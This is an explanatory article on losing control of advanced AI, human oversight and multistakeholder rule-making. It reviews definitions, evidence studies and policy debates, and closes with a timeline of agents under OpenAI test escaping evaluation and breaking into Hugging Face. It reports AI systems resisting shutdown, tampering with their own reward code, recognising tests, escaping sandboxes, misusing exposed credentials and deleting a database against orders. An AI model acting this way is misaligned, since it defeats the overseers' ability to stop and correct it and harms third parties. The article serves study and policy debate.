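# Human oversight and multistakeholder rule-making as responses to the risk of losing control over advanced AI

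## What loss of control, human oversight and multistakeholder governance mean

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Novelists and computer scientists discussed the idea for decades before governments took it up. At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, the governments present named control among the risks of the most advanced systems, and the term has since entered laws, company policies and United Nations documents. One response is to keep humans in control through public rules, and to have governments, companies, researchers and civil society write those rules together. Either part of this response is possible without the other, since a government could impose strict human control by decree, and a broad group of interested parties could decide that some system needs no human supervisor.

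The systems discussed here are mostly general-purpose AI models, the European Union's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into their products. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model by itself answers a prompt, while an AI agent uses tools such as a browser or a terminal to pursue a goal over many steps. According to UN News (2026), agents can increasingly plan tasks, write software and finish complex assignments with little or no human oversight. The Indian Express notes in *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* that an agent's errors can have consequences beyond a single conversation. A user who gets a bad answer from a chatbot can still decide not to act on it, but an agent may have deleted files before anyone reads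 the log of what it did.

### How bad must it be?

Published definitions of loss of control share a general idea but differ on how severe and how lasting the situation must be.

The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives the strictest of the well-known definitions. Its 2025 edition defines loss of control as a situation in which nobody controls one or more AI systems any longer and there is "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control as a risk from malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites Bengio's 2026 work for much the same idea, AI systems operating outside human control. The Korea Times reported in *AI industry debate* (2026) that the 2026 edition finds only early signs of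 the relevant capabilities in current systems.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. The panel, a body of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, describes a situation in which "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". Because "or" joins the verbs, failure at any one of them is enough, and the wording does not require the failure to last. The word "reliably" lowers the threshold further, since an operator who can stop an agent nine times out of ten cannot reliably stop it.

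A 2025 case shows how much these wordings differ. A coding system wiped a company's production database although its user had told it to change nothing. The UN panel's wording arguably covers this, because the user failed to direct the system. The safety report's 2025 wording does not, because people regained control without difficulty. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, use the case to compare the safety report with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, whose wording ("losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model") is close to the UN panel's. Both the code and the safety report came out of long consultations among governments, companies and researchers, but their definitions still differ.

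Some of the public disagreement over whether loss of control has already happened is about what the term means. In November 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that such events were already occurring, citing OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems that summer (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). Someone who uses the safety report's 2025 wording could accept all of Russell's facts and still deny that this was loss of control, because people stopped the agents.

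Stix and colleagues wrote their *Loss of Control Playbook* to replace the yes-or-no question with degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or expert definitions. Only 12 of these had an outcome concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed each of the 12 on two scales, severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and sorted the possible events into three degrees:

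- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. The deleted database is an example.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI system locks human administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but recovery is slow.
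- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as an event can be, and permanent. The example is human extinction, after which nobody remains to regain control.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of damage. They took the figure from a 2011 assessment in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They plotted damage of *d* dollars using the score 100 × log₁₀(*d*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so an extinction, at $550 trillion, scores 100 and the $1.4 billion line falls at 62. Eight of the 12 scenarios fell in the bounded range and four at the strict end. Because none fell below the line, they conclude that deviation is not loss of control, and that nothing that has happened so far counts as loss of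 control.

That conclusion is weaker than the vocabulary. People who write scenarios about AI tend to choose dramatic ones, so the absence of small accidents from the literature is little evidence of where the concept ends. The graph also contains less information than its two axes suggest, because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore falls on the diagonal, and the graph cannot show an event that is mild but unstoppable, or severe but brief. They acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect proxy. They also acknowledge that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events, which is a reason to record them whatever they are called.

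### Active and passive loss

Loss of control can be classified by severity or by how it happens. In active loss of control, the system works against or around its overseers. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they can no longer follow or reverse them.

*How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, gives a hypothetical example of active loss. An operator of a military logistics system finds that its data are unreliable and orders it to stop redirecting shipments. The operator sees the main interface confirm the order, but the shipments keep moving because a software agent to which the system had delegated part of the work issues changes through a separate service. Laboratory results also suggest that AI systems can evade human control. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, reporting on the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026,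 wrote that AI systems in controlled settings had overridden their own safety instructions to avoid shutdown.

According to the Eurasia Review article, control has failed once the accountable people cannot prevent, interrupt or contain the system's actions in the time available, whatever the cause and whether or not the agent "intends" to escape. The usually suspected cause is misalignment, in which the system pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The UN panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats misalignment as one possible route to loss of control. Stix and colleagues add malfunction as another, and expect it to remain a danger even if someone solves alignment.

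Passive loss of control can happen without any misbehaviour by the AI system. Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI system assess its claims. The system does this well, so the agency stops training caseworkers, and those who knew the rules retire. Ten years later, a minister learns that the system has been assessing one category of claim incorrectly. She can switch it off, but several million people would then go unpaid because nobody at the agency can do the work by hand. It would be hard to say when the agency lost control, and it would still pass the ordinary test of control, which is whether someone can stop the machine.

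Chin and colleagues' definition of control covers this case. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so a person or an institution can lose control without any machine gaining it. They also treat control as relative to who is supposed to have it and at what level. The minister can still cancel the contract, but the agency can no longer pay claims on its own. They relate their account to Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who describe a gradual loss of control in which economies, cultures and states drift away from human preferences as AI systems take over more of the work people used to do.

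This definition is so broad that it covers much that is not specific to AI. A city that cannot function without its electricity grid is in a similar position, and Chin and colleagues themselves say that the potential for loss of control, in their sense, has existed for a long time. Stix and colleagues, by contrast, left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain, so their three degrees suit the runaway logistics agent much better than the benefits agency.

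### Watching and stopping

Human oversight means that people watch an AI system's behaviour and have the information and standing to judge it. Control is the power to change, stop or reverse what the system does. Either can exist without the other. For example, a night-shift analyst who reads an agent's activity log and sees it copying files it should not touch has oversight, but no control if only the day manager has the password that halts the agent. The manager can stop the agent but sees only a weekly summary, so the files leave the building before the manager knows to act.

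Regulators often treat oversight and control as the same thing. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed how writers on management and on AI use the two words, and found the usage vague, inconsistent and sometimes interchangeable. The contrast between watching and stopping is closest to one in a study of company boards that they cite, by Cullen and Brennan (2017), in which control includes the ability to start, constrain or end an action, and oversight means monitoring what others do.

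Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by timing and level. In their account, control consists of technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and serves to detect failures, repair them or create incentives to prevent future ones. A fuel injector pump works too fast for any human to supervise, so engineers control it without oversight by fixing its limits in advance. An appeal to a human official after an automated decision is oversight. Manheim and Homewood argue that oversight meant to prevent harm needs a means of control. For example, an alarm that detects odd behaviour doesn't prevent harm unless someone can then intervene.

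The Eurasia Review article recounts an incident at the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, where staff could both monitor AI agents and stop them. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff detected unusual data transfers only belatedly, on 28 July, but they ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. A companion text to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between monitoring and stopping, with separate principles for human oversight and interruptibility.

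The 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI set out three common terms for human oversight. With a human *in the loop*, a person can intervene in every decision. At a bank that uses AI for loan decisions, for example, a loan officer would approve or reject each application after seeing the system's recommendation. With a human *on the loop*, people are involved in designing the system and monitor it in use. The bank's system would decide applications itself, and the officer would step in when something looked wrong. A human *in command* oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when and how to use it. At the bank, this would include the directors' power to stop using it for lending.

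None of these positions guarantees control. Manheim and Homewood point to systems in which the human in the loop is there to tick a box approving what a computer has already decided. This gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight" and may do harm if others become less careful because they think a human is checking.

Philosophers have tried to define what separates real human control from a veneer of it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, and its best-known analysis, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), sets two conditions. First, the system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Second, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its capabilities and bears responsibility for its effects. Suppose the bank's system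 keeps refusing applicants because of their postcode, against the law and the bank's own policy. It fails the first condition even if an officer signs every refusal. It also fails the second if the officer doesn't understand the system and the engineers who do have no responsibility for lending.

The tracing condition also matters for how people describe AI and its risks. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the panel's preliminary report defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the humans who build them, whereas the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, wrote in 2019 of "human-defined objectives". He concedes that the same report elsewhere attributes most of the harm to design and deployment decisions. Still, his complaint has some force against the phrase "loss of control" too, because people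 chose to run the agent and set its permissions.

### Who writes the rules

The standard wording for multistakeholder governance comes from internet policy. In 2005 the Working Group on Internet Governance, convened by the UN Secretary-General, described internet governance as something that governments, the private sector and civil society do "in their respective roles". In its description, they develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it. For AI, this means that governments, companies, researchers and civil society all help write the rules. Researchers need a place of their own because some questions, such as whether an agent can disable its monitor, are technical ones that officials and campaigners cannot settle.

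In multistakeholder rule-making, people from outside both government and the regulated industry help draft the text and have some say in its final content. This distinguishes it from three more familiar arrangements. In a public consultation, an authority drafts a rule, invites comments from anyone, and then decides alone; the commenters may never learn why it ignored them. Under industry self-regulation, companies write their own rules and usually judge their own compliance, as with most of the safety frameworks that AI companies have published. Treaties are negotiated and ratified by states and bind only states, even when many companies and campaigners attend the negotiations.

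The phrase "in their respective roles" leaves open the hard question of how much say each group gets. A government can read this as permission to keep the final decision, while a campaign group can read it as a right to an equal vote. Some existing bodies also fall between the categories. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and reviewers came from civil society groups and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But the writing team had full discretion over the text, and the report makes no specific policy recommendations, so these groups helped assess evidence rather than make rules.

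## The argument for public rules that keep humans in control

The argument for keeping humans in control of AI through public rules, with many parties writing them, has five premises:

1. People could lose control of advanced AI systems and might never regain it.
2. The companies that develop these systems will not prevent this well enough on their own.
3. People with the right information and powers can prevent it, or at least limit the damage.
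4. Public rules can make sure that the right people have that information and those powers.
5. Rules that governments, companies, researchers and civil society write together are better informed and more legitimate than rules that companies or governments write alone.

The first four premises support public rules of some kind, and the fifth is about who should write them. Someone who rejects the second premise can leave the matter to companies, and someone who rejects the third has reason to want a ban.

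Few texts assert all five claims. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closest. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, released it on 4 March. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, who advised Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. They want an off-switch for powerful systems, and independent overseers with authority to "understand, prohibit, and override" in place of industry self-regulation. They also want major decisions about AI's role in work and society to have democratic support, "not unilateral corporate or government decree". But the declaration only lists conclusions. The arguments for them come from other people, who often disagree about the other claims.

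### How good is the evidence that control could fail?

The theoretical argument for the first premise starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system reason to acquire resources, keep itself running and resist correction. For example, an AI built only to win at chess would win more games if nobody switched it off.

The philosopher Leonard Dung (2025) uses this idea to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. He argues that systems able to do this are feasible, and that competing companies and states will build them even though all would be safer if nobody did. He expects some of these systems to have the wrong goals, because alignment is hard, and to seek power, because power helps achieve almost any goal. The argument requires all four steps, so modest doubts add up. A reader who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the earlier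 ones, should think the conclusion is about 41% likely (0.8⁴). The case for rules doesn't require Dung's conclusion to be likely, since even a small chance of permanent disempowerment would be worth reducing.

Dung's argument leaves open whether real systems have the abilities they would need. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed the experiments on this question in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Their verdict is quite cautious, not the alarming one a reader might expect given that Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute. They examined active loss of control by power-seeking systems and left out passive loss of control, because it is harder to regain control of a system that resists correction than of one that is merely unpredictable.

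From the theoretical literature, Uuk and colleagues took eight properties that would contribute to this kind of loss. They then assessed 19 studies, some of which covered several properties, for three kinds of validity:

- **Construct validity** is whether an experiment measures the property it claims to measure. A model that lies in a test may be deceiving its overseers, or it may be imitating stories about deceptive AI from its training data.
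- **Content validity** is whether the experiment covers the whole property. A trial of persuasion in short debates leaves out persuasion over months of contact.
- **External validity** is whether the result would hold in real use.

Three of the authors separately scored each study on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and settled disagreements by majority vote. One "insufficient" made a study's evidence speculative. If most of its scores were "proceed with caution", the evidence made the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on whether the results supported it. A study needed at least two "reasonable" scores to make a property highly plausible or highly implausible. The authors then combined the studies of each property into a verdict and worked out how the verdicts would change under stricter or more generous scoring.

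| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning, using tools and pursuing goals unaided) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (making and maintaining copies of itself) | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that works in training and fails afterwards) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
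| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring of its behaviour) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and what situation it is in) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
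| Strategic deception (creating false beliefs to get a result) | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

The individual experiments show why the verdicts are guarded. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models for self-preservation by staging crises that threatened them with shutdown. Models took harmful steps to avoid it, but the scenarios left them no harmless way to pursue their goals, so the result may show problem-solving more than resistance to shutdown. Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models on a series of tasks that offered increasing scope for cheating. Some of the models then rewrote the code that computed their own reward, without having been trained to do so. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training did not eliminate it. The two studies of replication reached different conclusions about how close current models are to replicating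 themselves.

Uuk and colleagues sum up the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible". They use this phrase to rate the quality of the experiments, not the likelihood of losing control. Equally poor experiments would get the same rating whether or not the danger was real. They also do not combine the eight verdicts into an overall probability. The theorists they drew on treat the properties as necessary for loss of control, but nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact or whether they would be sufficient.

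The label is also less informative than it looks, because the scoring rules call a property "highly plausible" only if at least one study reaches that grade by itself. The seven assessments of strategic deception therefore get the same label as the single study of goal misgeneralisation, and 100 more studies of the same quality would not change it. This rule is too strict if the studies have different flaws, since several weak studies that independently agree are stronger evidence than one. It is more reasonable if they all share a flaw, as they do here, since no study scored "reasonable" for external validity. Perhaps none ever will for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic test of whether a model can spread across the internet would mean letting it try.

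The evidence is also old, since the review's search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered models released up to the middle of that year. The review reached a negative verdict only on situational awareness, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. These findings could both be correct, since a model may recognise a test only because it saw similar questions in training. The cause hardly matters to an overseer, though, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will pass either way. The review also leaves out the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

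None of the 19 studies addresses whether loss of control would be permanent, so that half of the first premise still depends on arguments like Dung's. Uuk and colleagues think their conclusion justifies sustained spending on better tests, monitoring and incident reporting, but does not justify dismissing the risk or short-term alarm. The declaration calls for more than this, so anyone who wants stricter rules on this evidence must also argue that waiting would do more harm than acting too early.

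### Will developers do enough unaided?

The legal scholar Kolt (2024) defends the second premise as a case of market failure. He argues that AI laboratories underinvest in safety because they are under pressure to outpace competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Suppose a test costs a developer $50 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, but only $20 million of that harm would fall on the developer. Running the test would leave the developer $30 million worse off in expectation, even though society as a whole would gain $950 million. If the test also takes two months, a competitor may release its model first.

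*Radical Optionality* sets out and partly accepts the opposite view, that competition encourages safety. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files, and a company known for such agents will lose sales and face lawsuits. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that market forces will do the most to keep AI under control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They point to self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the market leader, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise, which was more aggressive than Waymo, fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

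The Cruise example supports both sides, since a regulator took the licence away. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, in industries such as steamboats, meatpacking and mining, and that they ended when regulation made companies pay for their carelessness. In social media, they say, neither the market nor regulators did enough, partly because harms are so hard to trace to a particular product. So even these critics of special rules for AI accept that developers sometimes need outside pressure.

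The incentives are strongest for everyday failures, because a customer who loses a database knows whom to blame and can move to a competitor. The incentives are weaker when the damage falls on strangers, and weakest when it exceeds what the company is worth, because a court cannot take more than the company owns. Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at $550 trillion, which no company could pay, and nobody would be left to sue for it.

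Reputation did have some effect after the Hugging Face incident. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, OpenAI investigated, announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, and published more detail than it had to. A sceptical article in Lawfare argues that warnings about AI's dangers can also advertise its power. If so, an alarming incident may harm a company less than a mundane one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most such measures remain voluntary. The second premise is therefore fairly strong for rare disasters that harm outsiders, but much weaker for failures that customers notice.

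### Overseers, rules and the people who write them

Narayanan and Kapoor are among the best defenders of the third premise, although they oppose many of the conclusions others draw from it. They expect people to stay in control of advanced AI with methods engineers already use elsewhere. A circuit breaker halts a system when it crosses a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets access only to what its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible, or use simpler and more reliable AI systems to monitor more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human jobs will consist of controlling AI in these ways.

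Direct evidence on whether people oversee AI systems well comes from experiments that ask them to catch a system's mistakes, and from incidents in which overseers had logs and alarms and either acted on them in time or didn't. If trained people with good information routinely miss errors, the third premise is doubtful, and rules that add more such people will mostly add cost.

An older Lawfare article supports the fourth premise with an analogy to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft before it flies, and other rules cover who may fly it and how airlines maintain it. The article called for similar layers of rules for AI and welcomed President Biden's executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so these rules did not last long enough to test the analogy.

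The analogy is also weak because regulators know roughly how aircraft fail. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue that existing frameworks are not designed for loss of control. Regulators can rely on risk categories only if someone can foresee the harm, and can learn from experience only if people can recover from the first mistake. The legal think tank LawAI draws a different lesson from the same uncertainty, arguing that if transformative AI might arrive within ten years and nobody knows what it will be able to do, governments should focus on keeping their options open. Useful evidence would show whether rules such as the European Union's oversight requirement or California's provisions for outside verifiers enable people to act, whether voluntary pledges achieve as much without a law, and whether any of these measures can keep up with the technology.

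The fifth premise has supporters who disagree about much else. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, written for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) says cooperation among countries, developers, professional bodies and other stakeholders is essential for preventing risks and creating ethical norms. The *Manhattan Declaration* (2024), signed by Bengio and other scientists, calls for "a truly inclusive, global approach" to understanding AI as a basis for governing it. Neither position quite matches the premise, because norms are weaker than rules and a shared understanding of AI could still leave one government to write the law.

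The premise also combines two claims that may conflict, that involving many parties makes rules better informed and that it makes them more legitimate. Companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, so including them makes rules better informed. But it can also make the rules less legitimate, and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for barring AI companies from "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. The drafting of the EU's code of practice, with about a thousand participants, is a good test of both claims, because one can check whether outsiders changed the text and whether the companies then accepted it. The United Nations' attempts test whether the method works across borders, where no single authority can enforce the result.

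### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to special rules for loss of control. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades while institutions adapted. They prioritize resilience, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For example, they would prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks by hardening the networks of hospitals and power companies and giving the defenders AI tools of their own.

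In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because observations today can't reveal whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject attempts to put a probability on AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events or precise model to derive one from.

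The asteroid comparison is useful, but it supports their conclusion less than they suggest. Astronomers could measure the orbit cheaply and without risk of causing an impact, but the most informative experiments on AI may be too dangerous to run, as the review by Uuk and colleagues shows. The uncertainty about AI could therefore last until control is lost.

Narayanan and Kapoor's other main argument is that AI systems must earn trust before anyone gives them power. If a robot sent to buy paperclips quickly stole them instead, its owner would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory. This is a good reply to the old worry about a machine that takes its orders too literally, but it is weaker against a system that behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested. It also assumes that the danger begins with deployment, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face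 during an evaluation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, says that incident exposed a "huge blind spot in AI policy" (Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*). Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it, and they may turn out to be right.

Critics have also challenged the reasoning on other grounds. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with much of the economic case for seeing AI as normal technology, but argues that AI models acquire dangerous abilities that even their developers did not expect, and that this justifies extraordinary government action.

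Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in May 2026, in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They describe three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts activity because of harm that is anticipated but not yet demonstrated. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm. And it bypasses the normal policymaking process, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

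Their essay is mostly about misuse, and the test gives a different result for loss of control. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, a restriction on the developer falls on someone other than the culprit. But the developer is responsible when an agent escapes from its test environment. So if a legislature passed a law after open debate that required developers to contain and monitor their agents, the law would have only the first of the three marks.

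Despite their opposing slogans, the two camps agree on several policies. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers. A review in Jotwell notes that their argument does not undermine laws on present harms such as deepfakes. The camps disagree mainly about licences to build models and limits on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them.

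### Prohibition

Others think oversight rules are too weak for the most powerful systems, because no overseer could control those systems. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for building them. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* adopted almost the same two conditions five months later, alongside its demands for oversight of other systems.

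Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute take a harder line in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train AI systems without designing their goals, a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals that nobody chose. They also argue that engineers could not learn from the first failure of such a system, as they usually do, because it would kill everyone. They want an international treaty to monitor advanced AI chips, with states prepared to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort.

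If the prohibitionists are right, the third premise fails for superintelligence, and an off-switch would not help because the system would anticipate its use. But a ban is also a public rule. Officials would have to define the forbidden systems, inspect data centres and punish violations, so the prohibitionists depend on the fourth premise even more than those who only want oversight.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that anyone could enforce such limits. They see no AI equivalent of enriched uranium, which nuclear inspectors can track, and they say openly available models are only months behind the best ones. The point about open models is weaker against a ban on superintelligence than against limits on existing abilities, because nobody can copy a system that doesn't exist yet. Falling training costs are a more serious problem, since each year more organisations could afford to break the ban.

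A poll of 1,004 likely American voters, published with the declaration, provides some evidence of public support. In it, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. When choosing between approaches, 80% preferred keeping humans in charge, while 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. However, the organisers have an interest in the result, and the summary on the declaration's site pairs human control with "corporate accountability", which few voters would oppose.

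### Control for whom?

A further objection is that human control may mean control by a few people. Soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A force of perfectly obedient machines would count as fully under human control, but it would never refuse such an order.

Rules can concentrate power even when nobody intends it. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $20 million a year in compliance work. The largest companies can pay that, but a university has to close its project. Narayanan and Kapoor add that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, as in the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. Concentration also leaves only a few companies' researchers with the access that safety research needs.

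*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* tries to meet the objection by opposing AI monopolies as well as uncontrolled AI. These aims can conflict because open-weight models spread power widely, but no one can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension "inescapable" and don't expect compromise to resolve it.

The objection is strongest against licences and emergency powers, and weakest against duties that apply only to the largest developers, such as reporting incidents or admitting outside auditors. It is also one of the better reasons to accept the fifth premise. A government that alone decides when to shut down an AI system could use that power against a critic or a competitor of a favoured company. Including outside participants in the decision would at least make such abuse harder to hide.

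### Gradual disempowerment

All the positions so far concern AI systems that people might fail to control. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if every system followed its instructions. Economies and states have served people partly because employers needed workers and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them, and changes in the economy and the state reinforce each other.

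If AI systems did most of a country's work and their owners paid most of its taxes, a general strike would do the government little harm, and voters who wanted to reverse course would have to vote for a collapse in their own incomes. This would be true even if every system had a working off-switch and an attentive supervisor with nothing to report.

A smaller version of this may already happen inside organisations. Bollinger and colleagues conclude from a literature review and 14 interviews with practitioners that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators check the output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually give up authority they never meant to transfer. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but these suggest that monitoring should cover operators as well as agents.

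Slow change gives societies time to respond, as when reforms eventually followed the terrible working conditions that industrialisation brought. But workers won many of those reforms while factories still depended on their labour, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that leverage. Narayanan and Kapoor also take slow, systemic harms such as inequality and the concentration of power more seriously than a machine takeover, though they doubt that these harms would threaten humanity's existence.

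If the argument is right, rules for individual AI systems are not enough, and some rules would have to limit how much an institution may delegate to AI. A legislature could, for example, require a benefits agency to keep enough trained caseworkers to pay claims by hand for a month, even if the agency's AI system had never made a mistake.

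## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what human oversight missed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. OpenAI could have ended the test at any point, and some of its staff had seen agents break similar rules in late May, about six weeks before the attack.

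The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company ran the test with certain safeguards off to measure the full extent of the models' abilities. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which probably had no solution.

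### When the incident began

Accounts of the incident give different starting dates. *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a UN News story reprinted by Global Issues, places the hack of Hugging Face "between May and July". The break-in lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. The longer period comes from a brief on the incident by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where it covers everything the agents did in OpenAI's training and evaluations, including contacting one another and reaching the internet without permission.

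The confusion is understandable because in May some of OpenAI's agents also used Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July attack. Hugging Face's timeline, which skybrian excerpts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, begins on 9 July because it includes the agents' actions elsewhere before they got into Hugging Face.

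### Who noticed, and what they did

People noticed that something was wrong on at least five occasions. All but one of them worked for OpenAI.

| Date | Who noticed | What they saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
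| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call responders | Suspicious scanning of the research network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | They advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken over a shared software service, which then crashed | They rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| By 13 July | Hugging Face's security team | An intruder in its production systems | They shut the intruder out |
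| 19 July | OpenAI's security team | Unusual use of internal credentials | They began stopping the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. It attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but Hugging Face did not know which model the agents used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

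OpenAI discovered its role in the incident almost by accident. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. They learned that Hugging Face had already done so, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August, the same day an outside investigation was published.

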